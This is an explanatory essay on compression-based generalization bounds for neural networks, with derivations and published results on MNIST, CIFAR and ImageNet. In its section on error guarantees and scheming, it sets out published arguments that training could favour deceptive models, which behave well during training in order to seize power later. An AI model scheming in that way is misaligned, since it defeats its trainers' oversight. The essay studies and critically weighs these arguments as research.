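# Do compression-based generalization bounds show that deep learning favours simple hypotheses?

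## The question and the concepts behind it

A compression-based generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee on how often a trained model will err on new data. Researchers calculate it from the model's error on its training data, the number of training examples, and the number of bits the model occupies after compression. A smaller compressed model gives a better guarantee. Researchers have obtained informative guarantees for deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognition and language systems. Some of them take this as evidence that deep learning has a built-in Occam's razor, a tendency to arrive at a simple hypothesis among those that fit the data. The same tendency is a premise of some arguments that an AI system might deceive its trainers.

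### The random-label puzzle

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, by a method called stochastic gradient descent, until the network's outputs match the labels on the training examples. The goal, however, is accuracy on new examples. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source.

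Classical learning theory bounds this gap by considering every function the network could compute under any setting of its weights. If that class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a network that fits the training data well probably has a small gap. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks meet this condition. They replaced the correct labels in standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on them, without changing the architecture or the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so, but did no better than chance on new images because there was nothing to learn. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also fitted the training set and did far better than chance on new images.

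The experiment shows that the classical guarantee is trivial for these networks. One standard measure of a class's richness, Rademacher complexity, is defined by how well the class can match random labels, so here it is close to its maximum. Counting only the part of the class that gradient descent reaches does not help, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If that part were small, the generalization gap would be small on random labels too, and the networks would have shown high training error there. The networks also still generalized, if somewhat less well, when Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual devices for discouraging overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

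A network that can fit any labels can fit correct labels on its training images and wrong labels on another batch at the same time. So some settings of its weights do perfectly in training and badly on new images, but training on real data does not usually end up at one of them. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Training "favours" or "prefers" a kind of solution if it returns solutions of that kind more often than others that fit as well.

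Every learner needs some such bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the data, every learning method does only as well as guessing on unseen examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) observe in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all of those labellings are patternless, whereas real data are highly structured. A learner biased towards simple patterns could therefore do well on many real problems, and they argue that neural networks have this bias.

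Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the same answer to the puzzle and illustrates it with curve fitting. If some data points lie on a straight line and we fit them with a polynomial of very high degree, infinitely many curves pass through all the points. Adding a penalty that grows with the degree of each term makes the fit come out as the straight line, but the model can still fit a more complex curve if the data require it. Wilson calls this a soft preference for simpler solutions, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can express. The designer of the polynomial model chose this penalty, but nobody wrote one of this form into deep learning. If deep learning has this preference, it is a by-product of the architecture and the training method, and we need evidence that it exists.

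### Description length

Some authors use "simple" to mean that the weights are small, and others to mean that the function is smooth. Description length is the sense that connects the bounds with the arguments about deception. It is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code or programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis h, written K(h), is the length of the shortest program that outputs h. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is, in all likelihood, about as long as one that contains the whole list.

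Most objects cannot be compressed much, as a counting argument in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits, so when a large object does compress well, that reflects a real property of the object.

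No algorithm can compute K. If one could, a program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. The program would need a fixed number of instructions plus roughly 2 log<sub>2</sub> B bits to state B, and for large B that total is less than B. A program shorter than B bits would then print a string whose shortest program is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction. We can still bound K from above, because any program that outputs h, such as a compressed file together with its decompressor, shows that K(h) is at most the length of that program. Lower bounds generally cannot be proved, so a network that nobody has managed to compress may be complex, or it may have a short description that nobody has found.

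### Why a prior and a code are interchangeable

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that one fixes before seeing the data. It looks like a different kind of thing from a code, but each can be turned into the other. Take four hypotheses and give each a codeword so that no codeword is the beginning of another, which lets a reader tell where each word ends:

| Hypothesis | Codeword | Length in bits | Probability |
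|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

If we produce bits by flipping a fair coin and stop as soon as they spell a codeword, the chance of spelling 110 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, so the code gives hypothesis C a probability of 1/8. Conversely, if we start with the probabilities in the last column and want the shortest messages on average, we should give C a codeword of log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. In general, a codeword of length L corresponds to a probability of 2<sup>−L</sup>, and a probability P to a codeword of −log<sub>2</sub> P bits. By Kraft's inequality, a code of this type with given lengths exists exactly when the corresponding probabilities add up to no more than 1. Lengths must be rounded up to whole bits, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) includes in its statement of the result. For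 example, a hypothesis with probability 1/10 would need 3.32 bits and gets 4.

If the code is a programming language, the same conversion yields an Occam prior, which gives shorter descriptions more weight, typically in proportion to 2<sup>−K(h)</sup>. A hypothesis with a description ten bits shorter starts with about a thousand times the probability. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, makes predictions by weighting every program by its shortness and updating the weights as data come in. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it serves as an ideal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that researchers now regularly use it to help explain deep learning, though he doubts that it gives Occam's razor the foundation its advocates claim.

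Because every prior defines a code, the probable hypotheses always have short descriptions in some code. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of a longer report on deceptive AI, calls this "trivial simplicity" and distinguishes it from Occam's razor proper, the principle that hypotheses are more probable if they are simple by some independent notion of simplicity. Likewise, any training method returns some functions more often than others, and one could build a code afterwards that gives the frequent ones short codewords. The claim that deep learning favours short descriptions therefore has content only if one chooses the description language first, on other grounds.

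### How much the language matters

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. To run a LISP program on a machine that runs only Python, one can put a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of it. The shortest Python program for any object is therefore at most as long as the shortest LISP program plus the interpreter, and the same holds with the languages exchanged. So the two measures of complexity differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. Bédard draws the usual conclusion that the choice of language is irrelevant for long enough strings.

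The choice of description language can determine which of two short strings counts as simpler. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to modify an ordinary language so that a very short program prints any chosen long string. The invariance theorem still holds for the modified language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a compressed network of many thousands of bytes, but they can reverse the order of two hypotheses that are each a few hundred bits long. They also matter more in a prior than in a file size, because adding a constant to the length multiplies the probability, so a shift of 100 bits changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about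 10<sup>30</sup>.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that there is no encoding-independent fact about which individual models are simple. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, answers the charge of arbitrariness for a statistical method that chooses models by how far they compress the data. The refined form of the method prescribes a particular code, and the complexity it assigns does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down. This is a good answer for families of statistical models that meet certain regularity conditions, but it gives no privileged length to a single function, and still less to a goal. Carlsmith, who is concerned with goals, says it is unclear when the constant can safely be ignored.

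### From error guarantees to scheming

To compute a compression bound, researchers choose a way of encoding models before seeing the training data, compress the trained network in that encoding, and add to the training error a penalty that grows with the compressed size and shrinks with the number of examples. A poor choice of encoding weakens the bound but does not invalidate it. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, and only for new data from the same source as the training data. It is nonvacuous if it guarantees something better than random guessing. With ten equally common kinds of image, guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time, so a proof that a classifier errs on at most 95 percent of new images is correct but vacuous. A proof that it errs on at most 70 percent is nonvacuous, even if the classifier does much better.

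Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later for goals the trainers did not intend. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which a child who has inherited a company must choose someone to run it. The candidates include people who really want to help and schemers who act helpful until they have control. A scheming model and a faithful one can behave identically throughout training, so which one training produces depends on its inductive bias rather than on the data. If training favours the model that takes the least code to write down, the outcome depends on which of the two takes less code. Hubinger argues that the schemer does, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, and the shortest such goal is likely to be shorter than a full statement of what the trainers wanted.

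The route from the bounds to that conclusion has four steps:

1. Trained networks are compressible enough to yield nonvacuous bounds.
2. So training favours solutions with short descriptions.
3. So training favours goals with short descriptions.
4. Goals that lead to scheming have shorter descriptions than the goals the trainers intended.

Few people who discuss the bounds defend all four steps. The arguments for steps 1 and 2 come mostly from learning theory, and those for steps 3 and 4 mostly from writing on AI risk. One can accept either pair without the other.

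Step 1 is established. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed nonvacuous bounds for several standard image datasets in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), and later work extended such bounds to large language models. PAC-Bayes is a family of bounds in which the penalty is how far the learned distribution over models has moved from a prior fixed in advance.

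The dispute is over the other three steps. Goldblum and colleagues take step 2 almost in passing when they write that the compressibility of trained models "reflects their bias for low Kolmogorov complexity functions". But Wilson, who shares their view of deep learning, points out that one can evaluate a bound with any prior, including one that the training method does not use, so a valid bound does not by itself show which functions training favours. Step 3 moves from the whole function a network computes to one part of it, its goal. A network could be compressible overall even if its goal was not the shortest available. On step 4, Carlsmith grants that schemers may have some advantage in simplicity but suspects that it is very small.

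## How a compressed network yields an error guarantee

The guarantee has a short proof. The first step bounds how far a single classifier's error rate on a random sample of examples is likely to fall below its true error rate. The second extends that bound to every classifier on a list drawn up in advance. Compression is then used to calculate how large a margin of error the trained network needs.

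### From one classifier to all of them

Take a classifier h that does not depend on the training data, perhaps because somebody wrote it down beforehand. Let R(h) be its true error rate, the share of new examples that it gets wrong, and let R̂(h) be its error rate on n training examples drawn independently from the same source. Its mistakes on those examples behave like n tosses of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed rate is likely to fall below the true one. For any margin t,

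Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ e<sup>−2nt²</sup>

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. With n = 60,000 and t = 0.005, the right-hand side is e<sup>−3</sup>, about 5 percent. So we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate of such a classifier is less than half a percentage point above the observed one.

A trained network does not meet the condition, because training selected it for doing well on the same examples. Suppose we test a hundred classifiers, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking more than half a point better than it is. A few of them probably will, and a search for low training error tends to pick one of those.

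The remedy is the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so one can in principle list all the networks that training could return. With a million networks on the list, we could allow each of them a millionth of the total failure probability. But the list for a real network is so long that equal shares would be useless. The proof that Wilson sets out therefore divides the failure probability unequally. Before seeing the data, we give each hypothesis a prior probability P(h), with all of them adding up to at most 1. If δ is the total failure probability we accept, say 0.05, then h gets the share P(h) × δ. Setting e<sup>−2nt²</sup> equal to that share and solving for t gives each hypothesis its own margin:

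t(h) = √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

The trained network is on the list, so the inequality covers it too, even though the network depends on the data. The bound depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so halving P(h) adds only 0.69 to the numerator. A network with an extremely small prior probability can therefore still have a useful guarantee.

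### From probability to file size

Under an Occam prior, ln 1/P(h) is at most K(h) × ln 2, where the factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms. Any compressed file that reproduces the network gives an upper bound on K(h). If the file has C bits, we can replace ln 1/P(h) by

C ln 2 + 2 ln C

The second term accounts for marking where the file ends. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) instead assumes that no model is larger than 2<sup>72</sup> bits and adds a flat 72 bits. Anything the analyst fixes before seeing the data adds no bits, because the prior can take it as given. This includes the architecture, the decompression program and the seed of the random number generator.

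The penalty depends on the number of bits per training example. Zhou and colleagues used a version of LeNet-5, an early image classifier, with 431,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 13.8 million bits. With 60,000 training images, the formula gives a penalty of about 890 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything. To bring the penalty down to 50 points, the network would have to fit in about 43,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. Ordinary file compression does not come close to this, so researchers have to look for networks that already have short descriptions.

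### Why indifference among good networks saves bits

The formula so far uses the number of bits needed to single out one network. Often many networks would do equally well, and then the bits that specify the exact choice are unnecessary. Suppose 1,024 networks fit the data equally well and each has a prior probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>. Naming one of them takes 20 bits, but naming the group takes only 10, because the group's total prior probability is 1,024 × 2<sup>−20</sup>, or 2<sup>−10</sup>.

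Information theorists explain the saving with a story about two people, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Alice has to send Bob one of the 1,024 good networks and does not mind which. She also wants to send him another message, so she uses ten bits of it to choose the network. Sending the network takes 20 bits, but Bob knows her rule for choosing, so he can recover the ten bits of the message from her choice. The network therefore takes a net 10 bits to send. This trick is known as "bits back".

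PAC-Bayes bounds make this saving general. Instead of a single network, the analyst considers a probability distribution Q over networks, usually concentrated on good ones. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln [ Q(h) / P(h) ]

This equals the average cost of naming a network drawn from Q, minus the bits recovered from the random choice. In the example it comes to 10 bits, or 6.9 in natural logarithms. One version of the bound, due to David McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

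average R under Q ≤ average R̂ under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

If Q puts all its weight on one network h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln 1/P(h), and the bound is nearly the same as the previous formula. If Q is spread out, the KL term is smaller, but the guarantee applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, not to the error of any particular network.

Zhou and colleagues compressed LeNet-5 by deleting all but 1.5 percent of its weights and rounding the rest, which left a file of 8.1 KiB. They then added random noise to the remaining weights each time the network classified an image. Its accuracy hardly fell, so the exact values of the weights did not matter much. Treating the noisy networks as a distribution Q reduced the effective size by 1.88 KiB, to 6.23 KiB. With this they could guarantee an error rate below 46 percent on MNIST. At 8.1 KiB, their formula could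 not have guaranteed a rate below 53 percent, even for a network with no training errors.

### Compressing a network to a few thousand bits

Lotfi and colleagues reached a much smaller size by building the compression into the training itself. They start from random weights θ<sub>0</sub> and allow training to change them only in a limited number of random directions:

θ = θ<sub>0</sub> + Pw

Here θ is the full list of weights, w is a much shorter list of d numbers, and P (not to be confused with the prior) is a fixed random matrix. Changing one number in w shifts many of the network's weights at once, in proportions that P determines. Training adjusts only w. The seed of the random number generator reproduces both θ<sub>0</sub> and P, so a file that contains w is enough to rebuild the whole network.

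Chunyuan Li and coauthors introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how hard a task is. They looked for the smallest number of random directions in which a network could still learn the task, and harder tasks needed more directions. For a network with a million weights and a thousand dials, an ordinary random matrix P would have a billion entries. To make the method practical for larger networks, Lotfi and colleagues built P from much smaller random matrices, which was far faster and worked just as well.

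The next step is quantization, which restricts each number in w to one of a few allowed values, or levels, so that the file only has to store which level each number takes. Lotfi and colleagues train the levels together with w instead of spacing them by hand. Rounding makes this training difficult because a tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so gradient descent can't determine which way to adjust it. They use a common workaround: they round when computing the network's output but ignore the rounding when computing how to adjust w.

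Arithmetic coding then shortens the file further by using fewer bits for frequent levels than for rare ones. The average length per number is close to the entropy of the levels, −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of numbers that take level k. With seven equally common levels, the entropy is 2.81 bits. If one level accounts for 70 percent of the numbers and the other six for 5 percent each, it is 1.66 bits. The file must also contain the values of the levels, at 16 bits each, and their frequencies, because decoding requires both.

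Finally, the hyperparameter search adds to the length of the network's description. More dials lower the training error but lengthen the file, and the best compromise is not known in advance, so Lotfi and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the best bound. Since they made this choice after seeing the data, the description has to include it. Recording a choice among eight combinations takes log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. Their full list had four learning rates, 18 numbers of dials, five numbers of levels and two ways of initializing the levels. That makes 720 combinations, or 10 bits, although for some datasets they tried only part of the list.

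The guarantee therefore applies to a network that researchers trained in an unusual way to make it compressible. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) name this as a limitation of the best bounds for image models. They obtained bounds for language models without altering the original training.

### The MNIST guarantee in numbers

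For MNIST, the best setting in the 2022 work was 1,000 dials and seven levels. The formulas above give the following count:

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers with seven levels, after arithmetic coding | at most 2,810 |
| Values of the seven levels, 16 bits each | 112 |
| Frequencies of the seven levels, 10 bits each | 70 |
| Choice among 720 settings | 10 |
| Marking the end of the file | 23 |

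The total of about 3,000 bits is close to the 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits, that Lotfi and colleagues report. Multiplying 3,100 bits by ln 2 gives roughly 2,150. For 95 percent confidence we add ln 20, which is 3. Dividing by 2 × 60,000 and taking the square root gives 0.134, so the simple formula adds a penalty of about 13 percentage points to the training error. The confidence level hardly matters here, since demanding 99.9 percent would add only 4 more to the 2,150. The 10 bits for hyperparameter search add only about 0.02 percentage points to the penalty.

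Yet the published guarantee, including training error, is 11.6 percent, which is less than the penalty alone. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for coins of every bias, including a fair coin, whose share of heads varies most from one series of tosses to another. A good classifier is more like a coin that almost always lands on the same side, so its observed error rate is a much more reliable guide to its true error rate than the inequality implies.

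The effect is easiest to see for a network that makes no training errors at all. If its true error rate is p, the chance of getting n examples right in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−pn</sup> for small p. Setting this equal to the network's share of the failure probability, P(h) × δ, gives

p ≈ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / n

For the MNIST network this is about 2,150 divided by 60,000, or 3.6 percent. The simple formula gives 13.4 percent for the same file because it takes a square root, which makes numbers well below 1 much larger.

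Lotfi and colleagues used a form of the PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni, which keeps most of this advantage when the network makes some training errors. In the version that Zhou and colleagues state, the guaranteed error rate is the smallest value that the expression

(1 − e<sup>−γR̂ − c</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−γ</sup>)

takes as one varies the number γ. The quantity c is KL(Q‖P)/n plus small corrections, one of which covers the freedom to choose γ after seeing the data. For the MNIST network c is about 0.037. If the training error R̂ is zero, the best choice is a very large γ, and the expression comes to 1 − e<sup>−c</sup>, again 3.6 percent. If R̂ is 4 percent, the best γ is about 1.15. The numerator is then 0.079 and the denominator 0.683, which gives 11.6 percent. Working backwards from the published figure, we can infer that the compressed network got about 4 percent of the training images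 wrong. The simple formula would have guaranteed only about 17 percent.

With 95 percent confidence, the network misclassifies at most 11.6 percent of new digits from the same source, compared with 90 percent for random guessing. Across ten repetitions of the calculation, the bounds for networks trained from scratch varied by about half a percentage point.

### The free choice of prior

The theorem requires only that the prior's probabilities add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the training data. The prior does not have to describe how the data arose or what the training method tends to find, since a poor choice only loosens the bound.

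The guarantee depends on how networks are described. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random directions with pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and kept the other compression steps, the MNIST network took 6.5 KB and the error guarantee rose from 11.6 to 47.9 percent. Both guarantees are correct. The difference reflects how well each way of describing networks suits those that fit MNIST.

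The theorem also doesn't single out short programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the KL divergence stays the same if we transform the prior and the learned distribution in the same reversible way. Suppose a fixed rule pairs each hypothesis with another, so that many simple functions swap places with complicated ones. If we swap their prior probabilities too, the complicated functions get exactly the penalties that the simple ones had. An Occam prior is useful because networks that fit real data turn out to have fairly short descriptions, a finding about networks and data that doesn't follow from the theorem.

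Yang and colleagues use a different prior, the distribution of networks that the training method would return if the labels varied. Under this prior, a network has a small penalty in the bound if training often produces it, whether or not a short program can describe it. They can bound the penalty from the training run, but only by making an assumption they cannot check directly about how closely the network fits its data.

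The analyst may compare several priors after seeing the data, as long as the list of candidates was fixed beforehand and the bound accounts for the choice. Zhou and colleagues prove that the choice adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to the network's description length. Someone who tries a thousand encodings and reports the best bound has to add about 10 bits.

### The indifference to how the network was found

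The 95 percent refers to the draw of the training set. For at least 95 percent of possible training sets, no hypothesis on the list exceeds its limit. The guarantee therefore holds whether the network was found by gradient descent, by random guessing, or by a program that tried every file in order of length. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same guarantee.

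Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this deliberately in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They wanted guarantees for language models further trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Training with very few adjustable numbers gives a small file but makes learning difficult, so they first trained a "teacher" without tight limits on its size, then trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it. The student kept between 84 and 97 percent of the teacher's performance, and its changes to the original model were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Only the student's size enters the bound, although the student could not have learned as much without the teacher.

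This insensitivity makes a guarantee easier to obtain but harder to use as evidence of which hypotheses training tends to produce.

### Priors fitted to part of the data

The tightest published bounds use a prior that depends on some of the training data. The prior may do so, but it must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. An analyst can split the training set in two, train a network on the first part, and centre the prior on that network. The analyst then uses the second part to adjust the network and compute the bound. The same proof applies, with n now the number of examples in the second part. The file has to describe only the adjustment, so it can be very small.

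Lotfi and colleagues fitted such a data-dependent prior to half of the MNIST training images, which lowered the error guarantee from 11.6 to 1.4 percent. But the bound was best when they adjusted none of the network's parameters after that, so the second half of the images served only to test the network fitted to the first half. For a fixed classifier and 30,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points without any compression.

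Such a bound validly guarantees that the network works, but it does not explain why, because all the learning took place before the calculation began. The guarantee would be the same even if the first network were impossible to compress. Lotfi and colleagues call this "no explanation for generalization at all" and argue that only bounds with a prior fixed before training can account for everything a network has learned. They also point out that if the prior is independent of the data, the compressed network and a record of its errors together form a compressed copy of the training labels. This is not true of a fitted prior, because decoding the network would require part of the training data.

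Zhu and colleagues' bound applies to a language model that started from a pretrained network. It guarantees the accuracy of the whole model, but the compressed file describes only what the additional training changed. The bound therefore shows that the change was simple, but not whether the pretrained network was.

It therefore matters which kind of prior was used to obtain a quoted figure. Wilson shows how tight these bounds can be by citing a guarantee of at most 16.6 percent error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That bound used a prior fitted to 80 percent of the training images. The best guarantee in the same work for networks trained from scratch with a prior fixed in advance was 58.2 percent.

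## The case that the bounds vindicate a simplicity bias

Much of the case comes from researchers around Andrew Gordon Wilson at New York University. Wilson helped derive most of the recent bounds for image and language models and has published the most direct statement of what they mean. Wilson argues that the random-label experiments never required a new theory of generalization, because guarantees that use a prior over hypotheses had existed for decades and already accounted for the results. In Wilson's view, networks generalize because training favours hypotheses with short descriptions and real data contain simple patterns. The bounds let us measure how much of a network's performance this account explains.

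### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson sums up the guarantee as "Expected Risk ≤ Empirical Risk + Model Compressibility", where risk means error and "compressibility" is a penalty that grows with the model's compressed size. The formula does not include the number of weights. It can also guide the design of a learner, which would combine a flexible model that can reach a low training error on many kinds of data with a preference for short descriptions that keeps the penalty small. Solomonoff induction is the limiting case, since it considers every possible program and still has a guarantee whenever a short program fits the data.

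To show that the recipe works, Wilson fitted three polynomials to samples from three functions of different complexity. The polynomials were one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial matched or beat the other two at every sample size. Goldblum and colleagues ran a similar test with two image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a small network, does better on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while a much larger transformer does better on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They mixed the outputs of the two networks and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The mixture did well on all three datasets.

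In both tests the designer built the preference in, so the case also needs evidence about real data and ordinary networks.

For the data, Goldblum and colleagues use trained networks to compress labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images X, and the sender wants to transmit the labels Y. The sender can transmit a compressed classifier p and then spend a few more bits wherever p gives the correct label a low probability. For n images this yields

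K(Y|X) / n ≤ CE / ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log<sub>2</sub> K(p) + c) / n

Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels when given the images, CE is the average of −ln p(correct label), and c is a small constant. Writing out the 60,000 MNIST labels takes about 199,000 bits. The compressed MNIST network takes about 3,100 bits, and if it gets 4 percent of the labels wrong, a list of its mistakes and the right answers takes about 22,000 more. Together, the network and the list describe the labels in about an eighth of the space. Goldblum and colleagues also obtained substantial savings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

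They also prove a converse. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier whose description is short relative to the number of examples can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the training set. So a model of limited size can learn from a large dataset only if the labels are compressible, whatever the learning method. Real labels are compressible, and this part of the case is hard to dispute.

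### Guarantees for image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first nonvacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. They started from a network trained in the usual way and searched for a distribution Q that covered as many good networks around it as possible. Lotfi and colleagues report that the resulting bound guarantees an error rate of at most 16.1 percent on a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing is wrong half the time.

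A year later, Zhou and colleagues computed bounds for ImageNet classifiers. They applied the simplest compression bound to SqueezeNet, which other researchers had already compressed to about half a megabyte, and obtained a guaranteed error rate of at most 98.6 percent. They then lowered the bound to 96.5 percent by training and pruning their own network and accounting for its tolerance to noise. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so both bounds are just barely nonvacuous.

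The random-direction method of 2022 improved on these figures for every dataset. The table gives guaranteed error rates in percent, each using a prior fixed before training on the corresponding dataset.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues' method | Lotfi and colleagues, from scratch | Lotfi and colleagues, after training on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
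| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | – |

For ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues give an upper bound on the error rate of 93.5 percent in their tables but 94.1 percent in the text. The difference does not affect the argument, since under either bound the network could misclassify more than nine in ten images.

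The ImageNet guarantee is weak mainly because the compressed network is inaccurate. The network takes up 46.3 KB, or about 0.3 bits per training image. If a network of that size had made no training errors, the bound would have guaranteed an error rate below 20 percent. Using Catoni's formula, we can infer from the published figure that the network got roughly three quarters of the training images wrong. A more accurate network would have needed a larger file, and Lotfi and colleagues chose the trade-off between size and accuracy that gave the best bound. The ImageNet bound therefore applies to a simplified classifier that performs far worse than the networks people use.

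The last column of the table gives the bounds when training starts from a network already trained on another dataset. The file then has to describe only the changes to that network, which take fewer bits if the two tasks have something in common. For CIFAR-10, starting from an ImageNet network lowers the error bound from 58.2 to 35.1 percent. Lotfi and colleagues read this as a formal account of why pretraining helps, but note that the bound does not constrain what the network learned from ImageNet.

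### Tests that destroy structure

Loose bounds can still be informative if they change in the right way when the data change. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the random-label experiment, proposed testing whether a measure meant to explain generalization differs between real and randomized labels. Wilson points out that compression bounds pass this test, unlike the classical measures.

Lotfi and colleagues made the comparison on CIFAR-10 with two networks of 500,000 weights each. One was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The other was a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer and doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. They varied the number of random directions in which training could change each network and computed the bound for each number.

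On the original images, the convolutional network fitted the data with a shorter description and had a tighter error bound than the perceptron. Lotfi and colleagues then shuffled the pixels, which preserves the information but breaks up local patterns. The convolutional network became much harder to compress and lost its advantage. The perceptron's bound did not get worse, because the perceptron does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. When they shuffled the labels instead, every error bound for both networks was 100 percent. Networks trained with few directions could not fit the labels, and those with enough directions to fit them compressed to a file larger than the data.

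The result for shuffled labels was inevitable, because nothing can predict random labels and any valid bound must therefore be vacuous. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and almost no such list can be shortened, so a network that reproduces them all must have a description of about that length. For a network with no training errors the guarantee is 1 − e<sup>−c</sup>, where c is now 166,000 × ln 2 / 50,000, or ln 10. The guarantee is then 90 percent, exactly the error rate of guessing. The much smaller files that real labels allow do support the case. The pixel experiment is also informative, because the bound's validity alone did not determine the result. It shows that the compressed size depends on how well the architecture suits the data.

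Zhou and colleagues found a weaker form of the same contrast in 2018. They trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with none, some or all of the labels randomized, then deleted more and more of the weights. Every network could lose half its weights and keep almost all its training accuracy, even if all its labels were random. Beyond that point, training accuracy fell faster in networks trained with more random labels. Modest compressibility is therefore no sign that a network has learned a real pattern, so the argument has to rest on extreme compression.

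Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity extends beyond the kind of data a network was designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the results. The network's main built-in assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related, was false for these images. It still classified new rows well, and the compression bound came close to its measured error. They conclude that a preference for low complexity explains almost all of the network's success on these tables. The experiment does make it unlikely that compressible solutions exist only where an architecture was tailored to the task.

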